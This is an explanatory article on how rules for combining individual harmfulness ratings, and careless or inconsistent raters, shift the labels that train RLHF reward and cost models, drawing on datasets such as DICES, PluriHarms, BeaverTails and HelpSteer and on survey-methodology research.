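# How combining individual harmfulness ratings shifts the training signal

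## From individual harm ratings to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, after it can produce fluent text. People judge samples of the model's output, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores new outputs, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Developers use RLHF to make models more helpful and less harmful. To reduce harm, they need people to judge how harmful a prompt or a response is.

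People often disagree about what is harmful. If a developer asks five people to rate the same text, some rule has to combine their ratings, because the reward model usually learns from a single rating. Dataset papers tend to describe this rule in a sentence or two. It deserves more attention because it determines the target that the reward model learns, and different rules can produce opposite targets from the same ratings.

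A *rater* is a person or an AI judge who gives a harm rating. A *harm rating* is one rater's judgement of how harmful one item is, on a stated scale such as 0 to 100. An item's *panel* is the set of raters who judged it. The *combined label* is the single number or class that the developer computes from the panel's ratings and uses for training.

### One exchange, five raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, and the chatbot answers with a list. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example of a test prompt that splits raters. The chatbot's answer is hypothetical, as are the five ratings of the exchange: 10, 20, 40, 85 and 100, where 100 means maximum harm. The developer treats any rating of 50 or more as a flag.

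| Rule | Working | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 255 ÷ 5 | 51 |
| Median | middle rating of the five | 40 |
| Majority after a cut-off | 2 of 5 ratings reach 50 | safe |
| Share of raters who flag | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe if any criterion is flagged, then majority | 3 of 5 raters flag a criterion | unsafe |
| Mean of the three closest ratings | (10 + 20 + 40) ÷ 3 | 23 |

The mean falls just on the harmful side of the cut-off and the median on the safe side. They differ because the ratings are *skewed*: most sit at one end of the scale, with a tail or a second cluster towards the other. With an odd number of raters, the median reaches the cut-off exactly when a majority of the ratings do. The share of raters who flag harm shows how divided they are but ignores how far each rating is from the cut-off, so a rating of 49 counts the same as a rating of 10.

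The criterion rule needs more information than the five overall ratings. Suppose each rater also answered a list of yes-or-no questions, and the rater who gave 40 found the exchange mostly harmless but answered "yes" to one question about dangerous advice. That one "yes" makes the rater's verdict unsafe, so the number of unsafe verdicts rises from two to three. The rule only turns each rater's answers into a verdict, so the developer still needs a second rule to combine the verdicts.

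*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) documents a use of the criterion rule in DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset built largely at Google to study how safety judgements vary. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies over conversations of at most five turns. For the smaller of the two sets, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

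A rater's verdict was unsafe if any answer was "yes", and unsure if no answer was "yes" but at least one was "unsure". Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The larger set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes an item from DICES-990 that asks in a single question whether the reply is unsafe for any reason, so the rater does the combining.

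The criterion rule is biased toward labeling conversations unsafe because a single "yes" is enough. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, a harmless conversation would be labeled unsafe 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). A mistaken "no" matters less, since a "yes" to another question can still get the conversation labeled unsafe.

### From label to reward

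The reward model is then trained on each exchange and its combined label. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical construction at the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers added one layer to a large language model to convert its internal representation of the end of a response into numbers, then trained the whole model to match the raters' scores. Their raters judged helpfulness and related qualities, but the same construction works for harm.

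In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. The cost model learns to score unsafe exchanges above zero and safe ones below it. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, both models score them, and the training algorithm raises the reward while holding down the cost, adjusting the weight on cost as it goes.

In the self-harm example, an "unsafe" label trains the cost model to score the exchange above zero, and later training pushes the language model away from similar answers. A "safe" label does the reverse. Neither step uses the five individual ratings, so a 51 that all five raters agreed on has the same effect as a 51 produced by two high ratings and three low ones.

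### Three ways for the label to go wrong

If the rater who gave 10 drops out, the mean of the other four ratings is 61, ten points higher than before. If the rater who gave 100 drops out instead, the mean falls to 39. These shifts change individual labels, but they roughly cancel over thousands of items, as long as the raters who leave are strict as often as they are permissive.

If the departing raters are mostly permissive, the shifts are all upward, and adding more items will not cancel them out. A consistent shift is worse than a large shift on one item, because the reward model learns it as though it were a fact about harm.

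The label can also depend on which raters were asked. The five raters can form ten different panels of three, with mean ratings from 23 to 75. A majority flags the exchange only in the three panels that contain both the 85 and the 100, and the other seven label it safe. A panel's label is wrong if it differs from the *population value*, the combined label that would result if every rater in the intended population judged the item. If that value is "harmful", the seven panels produce a *miss*, a harmful item labelled safe. If it is "safe", the other three produce a *false alarm*. Larger panels reduce this instability, but they don't correct a consistent shift in one direction when the extra raters come from the same pool.

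*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists shifted means, directional bias and instability in small panels as consequences of inconsistent raters, and reports evidence for all three in the PluriHarms ratings.

### Level, spread and repeat inconsistency

Calling a rater "noisy" can mean several things. In the made-up table below, four raters judge four prompts and then a reworded version of the lock-picking prompt. Raters B, C and D each differ from rater A in only one respect.

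| Rater | Weather | Lock-picking | Drug dosage | Bomb-making | Lock-picking, reworded | Level (mean of first four) | Spread (highest minus lowest of first four) | Repeat gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 55 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 45 | 90 | 45 |

*Rater level* is how high a rater's ratings are on average, and B is stricter than A. *Rater spread* is how widely a rater's ratings vary across different items. A's wide spread is reasonable here because the prompts differ in harmfulness, while C's narrow spread may mean that C barely distinguishes a weather question from a bomb recipe. *Repeat inconsistency* is how much a rater's ratings differ when they rate the same or an equivalent item again. Only D shows any, and it isn't visible in the first four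 columns.

In real data, raters' habits are rarely easy to separate from differences between prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used raters from two vendors to compare pairs of responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to HelpSteer2. One vendor's raters mostly gave firm verdicts in one direction or the other, while the other vendor's raters hedged. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, but they also note that the second group may have had easier prompts, on which the responses differed less. The spread of ratings alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

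Repeated items can show how consistently a person rates, but few datasets have them. PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, has some. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap was 35 points. Because they selected cases with large gaps, the average indicates how severe inconsistency can be but not how common it is.

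For datasets without repeats, the *inconsistency ratio* divides a rater's variance within one harm theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's own ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings vary as much within the theme as they do across all of the rater's ratings. But the prompts within a theme differ, so part of that variance may come from a careful rater separating mild cases from severe ones.

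### Biased compared with what?

Calling a set of ratings "biased" is not very informative without specifying the standard they should have matched. A developer might use a written policy, expert judgement, or the average view of the population the system is meant to serve, and these can differ a lot.

Aroyo and colleagues had a trust-and-safety expert label every conversation in DICES-350, with a pool of five experts to verify each label. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert alone rated 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone rated 4% unsafe, so the crowd was more permissive than the experts overall. Collecting more ratings would measure this gap more precisely but wouldn't show which side is wrong.

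Two features of the design limit how far the 34% generalizes. The researchers chose about as many unsafe conversations as safe ones, unlike the mix in ordinary traffic. They also balanced the crowd across demographic groups instead of matching the country's make-up, so even the crowd's average does not represent American adults as a whole. Separately, the experts write the rater guidelines, so their judgement is closer to written policy here than it may be elsewhere.

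*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a public panel with raters trained on a safety policy. Its dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image, rated for harm by 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The public's ratings differed considerably from those of the policy-trained raters. Some of that difference comes from the sampling, because the researchers prioritized images on which the policy-trained raters disagreed with each other.

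An AI judge's ratings can correlate strongly with the human average and still differ consistently from it over what counts as harm. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared ratings of the DICES-350 conversations by GPT-4, now an old model, with the share of human raters who flagged each one, and found a correlation of 0.61. With its ratings reduced to safe or unsafe, GPT-4 tracked the human average better than about four in five individual raters did. Yet it called 27 conversations safe that most people had flagged, mostly harmless-looking advice on medical, legal or personal matters. It called another 21 unsafe that most people had passed, often because the chatbot had failed to condemn a biased remark.

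### What dataset builders do

Aroyo and colleagues put the usual panel at three to five raters. The table compares DICES with six other datasets, two of which concern response quality and are included because their rules for combining ratings are unusually explicit. The only dataset not yet mentioned is PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails from the same group at Peking University. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) paired human raters with an AI for it.

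| Dataset | Item judged | Raters per item | Scale | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | chatbot's last reply | 123, of whom 104 kept | 16 questions: yes, no, unsure | one "yes" makes a rater's verdict unsafe; majority vote for comparison with experts |
| PluriHarms | prompt | 100 | 0–100, with an example at each end | all individual ratings kept |
| BeaverTails-330k | question and answer | 3.34 on average | 14 harm categories | safe only if free of risk in all 14 |
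| PKU-SafeRLHF | question and answer | people and AI jointly, from a team of 28 people | 19 harm categories, three severity levels | safety label with a severity level |
| DIVE | prompt and image | about 32 | five points, for harm to self and to others | higher of a rater's two scores, in the analysis of group agreement |
| HelpSteer2 | helpfulness of a response | 3, or 5 after strong disagreement | 0–4 | three most similar ratings kept; sample dropped if they still differ by more than 2 |
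| HelpSteer3-Preference | which of two responses is better | 3–5 | −3 to 3 | mean of the three most similar ratings, rounded; same limit on disagreement |

The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 labelled pairs but only 99,734 unique ones, which suggests that it lists each rater's label separately instead of merging them. Raters in that release agreed on whether a pair was safe or unsafe about 82% of the time. In the smaller release, every pair had a single rater. Ji and colleagues used the smaller release for the experiments in the BeaverTails paper, so their reward and cost models learned from individual raters' labels.

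The two HelpSteer datasets, by contrast, exclude outlying ratings before combining the rest. For the self-harm exchange, keeping only the three closest ratings lowers the mean from 51 to 23, because the two alarmed raters count as outliers. Dropping an outlier may be sensible when that rater has misread a coding question, but in harm ratings the outlier may be the one person who noticed the danger. Neither dataset provides a test of this, because Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe material out of HelpSteer3-Preference, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines told raters to flag it.

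Discarding dissenting ratings also inflates a dataset's measured agreement. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.465 at the start, 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and removed untrusted raters, and 0.791 after the final filtering. The released data excludes about half of all the ratings collected. The gap is larger for preferences between pairs of HelpSteer2 responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.389 over some 12,000 pairs, compared with 0.878 for the 9,125 pairs in the filtered release, and the higher figure is mostly a result of the filtering.

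The two laboratory papers from 2025 still rely on human raters. Wang and colleagues barred their raters from using language models, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for this work despite having access to the strongest models. Rastogi and colleagues tested language models as judges but held that such methods cannot fully reproduce people's experience of harm. The main argument for combining human and AI raters is consistency, which Ji and colleagues say improved in PKU-SafeRLHF when an AI joined the human raters. But an AI judge that applied the same mistaken standard to every item would also improve consistency.

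## Why variable ratings move an average on a bounded scale

A rater who clicks without reading gives similar ratings to a weather question and a bomb recipe. These careless ratings pull every item's mean towards the same point on the scale, and a short calculation gives the size and direction of the shift.

### Ratings that ignore the item

Suppose a share *c* of an item's ratings ignores the item, and those ratings average *m*. The remaining ratings come from attentive raters and average *u*. The observed mean is then

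(1 − *c*)*u* + *cm*

which differs from *u* by *c*(*m* − *u*). The shift grows with the share of careless ratings and with the distance between the careless and attentive averages.

If 30% of the ratings are careless and average 50, an item that attentive raters put at 90 gets a mean of 78 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50). An item they put at 10 gets a mean of 22, and an item at 50 stays at 50. Severe items therefore look milder and benign items look worse, and the gap between the items at 90 and 10 shrinks from 80 points to 56.

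With five raters per item, about 17% of panels would contain no careless rating and about 16% would contain three or more, so equally severe items would get very different labels. With 500 raters per item, this variation would nearly disappear, but the mean would settle at 78 instead of 90.

Careless ratings can raise or lower a dataset's overall average. If attentive raters score 900 benign prompts at 10 and 100 severe ones at 90, the average is 18, and careless ratings raise it to 27.6. With 100 benign prompts and 900 severe ones, the same carelessness lowers the average from 82 to 72.4. With an even split, the average stays at 50, although every prompt's score moves by 12 points. A developer who removes careless raters and finds the dataset's average unchanged therefore can't conclude that the individual labels were sound.

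Attentive raters can produce the same averages as careless ones. A rater who avoids extremes by moving every rating 30% of the way towards 50 also turns a 90 into a 78 and a 10 into a 22. Rater C in the earlier table, who gave the weather question 35 and the bomb-making prompt 55, may be doing this. We could tell the two kinds of rater apart from their individual ratings, because only the attentive rater's would still rise and fall with the items.

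The formula is simplest when *c* and *m* are the same for every item, but they may vary. If raters skim long conversations more than short ones, *c* is larger for the long ones, and the labels on those conversations move further.

### Where careless ratings land

Careless ratings don't always average 50. Some people drag the slider to one end, and others agree with whatever the question proposes. If the software records an untouched slider at its starting position, that position becomes *m* for those ratings.

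Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, estimated where careless answers fall on a slider. People answered 18 questions about how they experienced their own height and how free they felt to make decisions, first on sliders and then on five-point scales. The researchers fitted a model with an attentive group and a careless group. In the model, an attentive person's answer depends on their attitudes and on the question, including whether it is worded positively or negatively. A careless person's answer comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the question.

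The fitted distribution for careless answers was Beta(0.388, 0.728). A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which here is 0.388 ÷ 1.116, or about 35 on a 0–100 scale. Few answers are near 35, because a beta distribution is concentrated near its two ends when both parameters are below 1. This one puts about 35% of answers below 10 and about 9% above 90.

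With *m* at 35 instead of 50, the severe item in the example falls from 90 to 73, and the benign one rises from 10 to 17. Items between 35 and 50 now drift downwards instead of upwards. The change matters most near a cut-off. With both *m* and the cut-off at 50, careless ratings can't move an item's expected mean across the cut-off. With *m* at 35, they pull the expected mean below the cut-off for any item that attentive raters put between 50 and 56, which produces misses if the attentive raters were right.

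These numbers come from personality-type questionnaires, not harm ratings. The 30% share is also far higher than the 8% Zhang and colleagues found on sliders and the 4.7% they found on five-point scales. At 8%, the severe item's average falls only from 90 to 85.6. Everyone used the sliders first, so the difference between the two formats may reflect the order. The model also counts anyone who doesn't fit the attentive pattern as careless, whatever the reason. In simulations where careless people stuck to one end of the slider, the model estimated their share at 7.5% on average when the true share was 5%.

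*m* can also be high. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire about sustainable development. One item was an instruction to choose "Neutral", but 126 students chose something else, and 122 of them picked "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". On a 0–100 scale, these 126 answers would average about 85. That is probably too high for careless answers in general, because students who ticked the midpoint throughout would have passed the check.

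The table applies each value of *m* to four items, with 30% of ratings careless.

| Source of *m* | *m* | Item at 10 | Item at 45 | Item at 55 | Item at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 50 | 22 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 78 |
| Slider answers, Zhang and colleagues | 34.8 | 17.4 | 41.9 | 48.9 | 73.4 |
| Failed attention check, Ertuna and colleagues | 84.5 | 32.4 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 88.4 |

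With a cut-off of 50, the low *m* causes a miss on the item at 55, and the high *m* causes a false alarm on the item at 45. A developer who knows only that 30% of ratings are careless can't predict which error will be more common.

Removing the 126 students changed the average total score by only about a quarter of a point on a 36-item scale. The means changed most for the six items with reversed wording, where agreeing indicated low awareness. Agreeing with everything raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reversed ones, so part of the effect cancels in the total. A harm dataset in which raters answer "how harmful is this?" for every item has no reversed items, so a rater who habitually moves the slider to the right raises every label that isn't already at the top.

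### Rare answers and common answers

In June 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported an online survey in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey that summer with 600 people and then with another 688. They kept the CDC's questions, panel provider and sampling method, but added checks. Some tested attention, for example by having respondents pick which of four words was most closely related to a target word. Others were questions whose only sensible answer was "no", such as whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. They classed anyone who failed a check as problematic, which was 23% of the first sample and 33% of the second.

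Before any filtering, 4% of each sample again reported drinking or gargling bleach. In the first sample, 37.9% of problematic respondents reported swallowing or gargling household cleaner, soapy water or diluted bleach, compared with 1.3% of everyone else. The mixture formula gives an overall rate of 0.767 × 1.3% + 0.233 × 37.9%, or 9.8%. A survey without checks would therefore have reported more than seven times the rate among people who passed them.

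More common answers changed less. Litman and colleagues report that problematic respondents were two to three times as likely as the others to say they had used household cleaner on their skin, and eight to 29 times as likely to report drinking or gargling bleach. For the skin question in the first sample, however, their percentages of 37.9 and 9.8 imply a ratio closer to four. More than half of each sample said they were cleaning their homes more often, but problematic respondents instead under-reported this increase by close to 20%.

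The expression *c*(*m* − *u*) predicts this pattern. When the true rate *u* is near zero, almost any *m* is higher, and even a small upward shift can multiply the rate. When most attentive people answer "yes", *m* is probably lower than *u*, which shifts the rate down.

Litman and colleagues distinguish two answering habits that determine *m*. Random answering moves every rate towards the middle, which fits the under-reporting of housecleaning. Yes-saying raises every rate and makes unrelated answers correlate. People who claimed impossible things, such as the fatal heart attack, were more likely to report swallowing cleaning products (correlation 0.44).

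The ratios probably overstate what an ordinary careless rater does. Some of the checks caught people for saying "yes" to an absurd question, so that group was likely to say "yes" often elsewhere too. In the second sample, nobody in the non-problematic group reported swallowing a cleaning product, partly because the researchers removed twelve people from the group who had passed the earlier checks but did report it. Nine of them didn't confirm the answer when asked again, two said it had been an accident, and the last claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and described the method as "YXgyvuguhih". CloudResearch, one of the authors' affiliations, also makes a tool for screening online respondents. Even so, the gap in the first sample, which didn't have the extra confirmation step, was very large, at 37.9% versus 1.3%.

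Harm can be very rare in ordinary chatbot traffic. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful and attentive raters flag exactly those. Suppose 5% of ratings are careless, and 30% of the careless ratings are flags, regardless of the conversation. Attentive flags then make up 0.95% of all ratings and careless flags 1.5%, so about 61% of the flags are careless. If half the conversations were harmful, as in a deliberately balanced dataset, careless ratings would make up only 3% of the flags. A panel that works well on a balanced test set may therefore do much worse on live traffic.

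### Why ratings can't vary much near the ends

A scale with ends also limits how much ratings can vary at a given mean. Let *u* now stand for the mean of all of an item's ratings, careless or not, and let *r* be any one of them. Because *r* lies between 0 and 100, *r*(100 − *r*) is never negative, so *r*² is never more than 100*r*. The mean of *r*² is therefore at most 100*u*. The variance is the mean of *r*² minus *u*², which gives

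variance ≤ *u*(100 − *u*)

At a mean of 50, the variance can't exceed 2,500, which is a standard deviation of 50 points. It reaches that limit only if half the panel chooses 0 and the other half chooses 100. At a mean of 90 the standard deviation can't exceed 30, and at a mean of 98 it can't exceed 14.

The spread of an item's ratings also limits their mean. If raters disagree enough that their ratings have a standard deviation of 40, the mean must lie between 20 and 80. At either end of the scale, any variability moves the mean inwards. If an item deserves 100, for example, every rating that differs from 100 is lower.

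Researchers who study the quality of video streams and phone calls have worked with this limit for years. They ask people to rate a service and average the answers into a mean opinion score. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, state the limit for any bounded scale, along with the "SOS hypothesis", where SOS stands for the standard deviation of opinion scores. According to the hypothesis, the actual variance is a constant fraction *a* of the maximum. On a 0–100 scale this becomes

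variance = *a* · *u*(100 − *u*)

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. Researchers estimate *a* separately for each kind of service by fitting this curve to the means and variances of many test conditions. Multiplying all the ratings by a constant leaves *a* unchanged, but asking people to use a different scale may not.

For yes-or-no ratings, *a* is always 1. If a share *p* of raters flags an item, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *p* alone determines it. On the 0–100 scale, the five ratings of the self-harm exchange (10, 20, 40, 85 and 100) have a variance of 1,264. The maximum for their mean of 51 is 2,499, so those raters were about halfway to complete polarization.

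*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) cites earlier estimates of *a*, with a median of 0.24 over 28 sets of test results from many applications and 0.15 over six sets of image-quality ratings. If *a* is 0.24, ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of about 24 at a mean of 50 and about 15 at a mean of 90. All these ratings concern media quality. For harm ratings, *a* could easily be larger, since people who agree that a video stutters may still disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

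Pieper and Voran also propose their own model, which treats a rating on a five-point scale as the number of heads in four coin flips, where the chance of heads is the item's position on the scale. The model implies that *a* is 0.25. In 17 of the 18 tests of speech, image and video quality they compared it with, the real ratings varied less than the model predicted. They suggest that people seldom give a middling item the lowest or highest score because they save those scores for extreme cases. In Zhang and colleagues' data, by contrast, the careless slider answers piled up at the ends.

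The difference offers a rough way to spot careless ratings. If 10% of an item's ratings are careless and follow Zhang and colleagues' distribution, while attentive raters all give it 100, the mean drops to 93.5 and the standard deviation is 22. With *a* at 0.24, ratings with that mean would have a standard deviation of only 12. A wide spread at an extreme mean is a good reason to look at the individual ratings, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a sincere minority who thought the item harmless could produce the same figures.

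The limit also applies to a single rater's ratings across items. If a rater's ratings average 10, their variance can't exceed 900, while ratings that average 50 can have a variance of up to 2,500. Ranking raters by raw variance will therefore tend to make very strict and very permissive raters look consistent, however careful they are. The inconsistency ratio partly avoids this because it measures each rater against their own ratings. But if a rater puts most of a theme's prompts near 0 or 100, the ratings for that theme still have less room to vary than the rater's other ratings.

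### When the average puts two items in the wrong order

If *c* and *m* are the same for every item, careless ratings shrink the differences between items but keep their order. If raters disagree more about some items than others, the order can reverse, even when every rater is attentive.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which typically run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed such ratings treated the categories as evenly spaced numbers, although only their order is known. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can lead an analysis to find differences that don't exist, miss ones that do and reverse the order of two means. Averaging several such ratings doesn't fix this.

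To see how a reversal happens, suppose each rater privately judges an item's harmfulness on a scale with no ends, then reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Any view below 1.5 becomes a 1, and any view above 4.5 becomes a 5. Private views of each item are normally distributed, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2 for item A, and a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for item B.

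| Item | Mean private view | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.23 |
| B | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% | 4.84 |

On average, raters think A is more harmful, yet A's mean rating is about 0.6 lower because the scale stops at 5. A rater whose private view of A is 8 can only report a 5, while a rater whose view is 2 reports a 2. The low views of A therefore pull the average down, and the very high ones can't offset them. Private views of B are close together, so most of them are reported as 5.

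The reversal depends on the two items having different spreads. If B's standard deviation were also 2, its mean rating would be 4.13, below A's. With equal spreads and the same cut-offs, the item with the higher mean view always gets the higher mean rating. Equal spreads are unlikely in harm data, because raters may nearly all agree about a bomb recipe but split over the self-harm question.

The private views may not be the right standard, though. If 5 means "as harmful as content can be", a view of 8 is hard to interpret. A developer could reasonably call B more harmful, since almost nobody rates it below 4. The bell curve is also a poor assumption when raters fall into two camps. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the cut-offs and the private views together. These models belong with the other corrections for raters discussed later.

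A more ordinary problem with treating categories as numbers is missing a real difference. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments in which people rate the output of two text-generating systems, one of which is truly better. They based the simulations on six sets of human ratings and varied the number of raters per text, the number of texts and the size of the true difference. An ordinal model, which uses only the order of the categories, detected the difference more often than a model that assumed even spacing, and did about as well with 50 texts as the other did with 100. Its advantage was largest when the ratings varied a lot and the true difference was small. The comparison favours the ordinal model, because models of that kind generated the simulated ratings.

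### When noise does cancel

Some variability averages out. Suppose a rater's considered view of an item is 60, and each rating has a random error that is equally likely to be high or low, with a standard deviation of 10. The nearer end of the scale is four standard deviations away, so it almost never limits a rating, and the average of many such ratings is 60. If the errors are independent, the variance of a panel's mean is the variance of a single rating divided by the number of ratings, as Pieper and Voran explain. The standard deviation of the mean therefore falls from 10 points with one rating to 4.5 with five and 1 with 100.

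If the rater's view is 95, the same errors no longer cancel, because ratings are capped at 100 while downward errors keep their full size. The long-run average is about 93. If the view is 100, the long-run average is about 96, and collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of that 96.

Differences in how strictly people rate can also cancel. Pieper and Voran allow each rater a personal bias, and the mean still converges on the true score if the biases average zero across the population of raters. In the middle of the scale, this condition holds if strict and permissive raters balance each other. They can't balance at the top, because no strict rater can give 120 to offset a permissive rater's 80. The condition also fails if unreliable raters lean in one direction, which is one possible interpretation of the 13-point gap between rater groups that Ghafouri and colleagues report.

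## Checking whether the less consistent raters are also more permissive

If the less consistent raters are also more permissive, their ratings pull labels towards "safe", and a developer who removed those raters would make the labels stricter, perhaps without meaning to. The evidence for this link comes from one analysis of one dataset, PluriHarms, and depends heavily on how the analysts measured consistency.

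### The PluriHarms ratings

Li and colleagues wanted prompts that people would disagree about. They took 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from harmless (level 0) to plainly harmful (level 1). For a prompt about illegal gun sales, the level 0 version asks how to buy a firearm legally, and the level 1 version asks for a guide to smuggling. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 versions, with a target of 64% of the selection at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2% at the two extremes.

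The researchers recruited 108 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for online studies, and excluded eight who failed an attention check. The other 100 each rated all 150 prompts in their own random order. For each one, they imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much harm that answer could do. The researchers told them to consider possible misuse whatever purpose the user claimed. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top.

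PluriHarms is better than most datasets for comparing raters because everyone judged the same prompts, so a difference between two raters' averages can't come from one of them having had milder prompts. However, no rater saw the same prompt twice, so the dataset can't be used to directly measure how consistently a rater scores a repeated prompt. Most of the prompts are also borderline, so a shift of a few points in the ratings will flip more labels at a cut-off of 50 than it would in ordinary traffic.

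The three attention checks, which each required a rating within a stated range, caught only severe carelessness. A rater who skims one prompt in five would still pass all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

### How the inconsistency ratio works

Without repeats to compare, Ghafouri and colleagues relied on the inconsistency ratio, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Three language models assigned each prompt to any of 36 harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. The researchers kept an assignment only if all three models agreed on it.
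2. For every theme in which a rater had judged at least five prompts, they took the variance of that rater's ratings.
3. They drew the same number of prompts at random from everything the rater had judged and took the variance again. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results.
4. They divided the variance from step 2 by the average from step 3.

If a rater gives the five prompts in a theme 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, the variance is 62.5. If random sets of that rater's ratings have an average variance of 900, the ratio of the first variance to the second is 0.07. Averaging these ratios over themes gives one ratio per rater.

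Most raters had a ratio below 1, so their ratings varied less within a theme than across themes. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median, the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average (t = 5.31). Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65.

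A correlation of −0.65 is strong by the standards of survey research, and it means that the ratio accounts for about 42% of the variance in raters' averages. The two halves still overlap a good deal. The reported t value implies that raters' averages have a standard deviation of about 12 points within each half. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a random rater from the more consistent half would be stricter than a random rater from the other half about 77% of the time.

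A developer can't identify the high-ratio raters in advance from a questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxicity online and several psychological measures. None of these predicted it well. The largest coefficient was for women, whose ratios were 0.04 higher, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

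In the same model, the variance of the ratio was more than four times as large between themes as between raters (0.036 and 0.008), so a rater's ratio depends a lot on which prompts a theme happens to contain. The standard deviation between raters was only about 0.09. I estimate from the published t value that the average ratio was near 0.85.

### What the headline figures compare

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out high-inconsistency raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix of the same ICML 2026 version doesn't support either figure as an effect of filtering.

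The 13.19-point gap is between the two halves of the raters. Because the halves are equal in size, the mean of all the raters is midway between their means, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The flips come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority label, with a cut-off of 50 for counting a prompt as harmful. They drew from three pools: all raters, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. Compared with the pool of all raters, the label changed for 17 prompts in the more consistent pool and for 11 in the less consistent one. Filtering out the less consistent raters therefore changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Only adding the changes from both pools, 28 of 150, gives about 18.6%.

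| Abstract's figure for filtering | Comparison that produces it | Effect of dropping the less consistent half (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 13.2 points | one half of the raters against the other | 6.6 points |
| Label flips for 18.6% of prompts | flips in both pools added together | 11.3% of prompts |

If a prompt's label flips in one pool but not in the other, the two halves disagree about that prompt. So if no prompt flipped in both pools, the sum of the flips, 28, is the number of prompts on which the halves disagreed. Both headline figures are then reasonable measures of how far apart the halves are, but both overstate how much a developer would change by removing one half.

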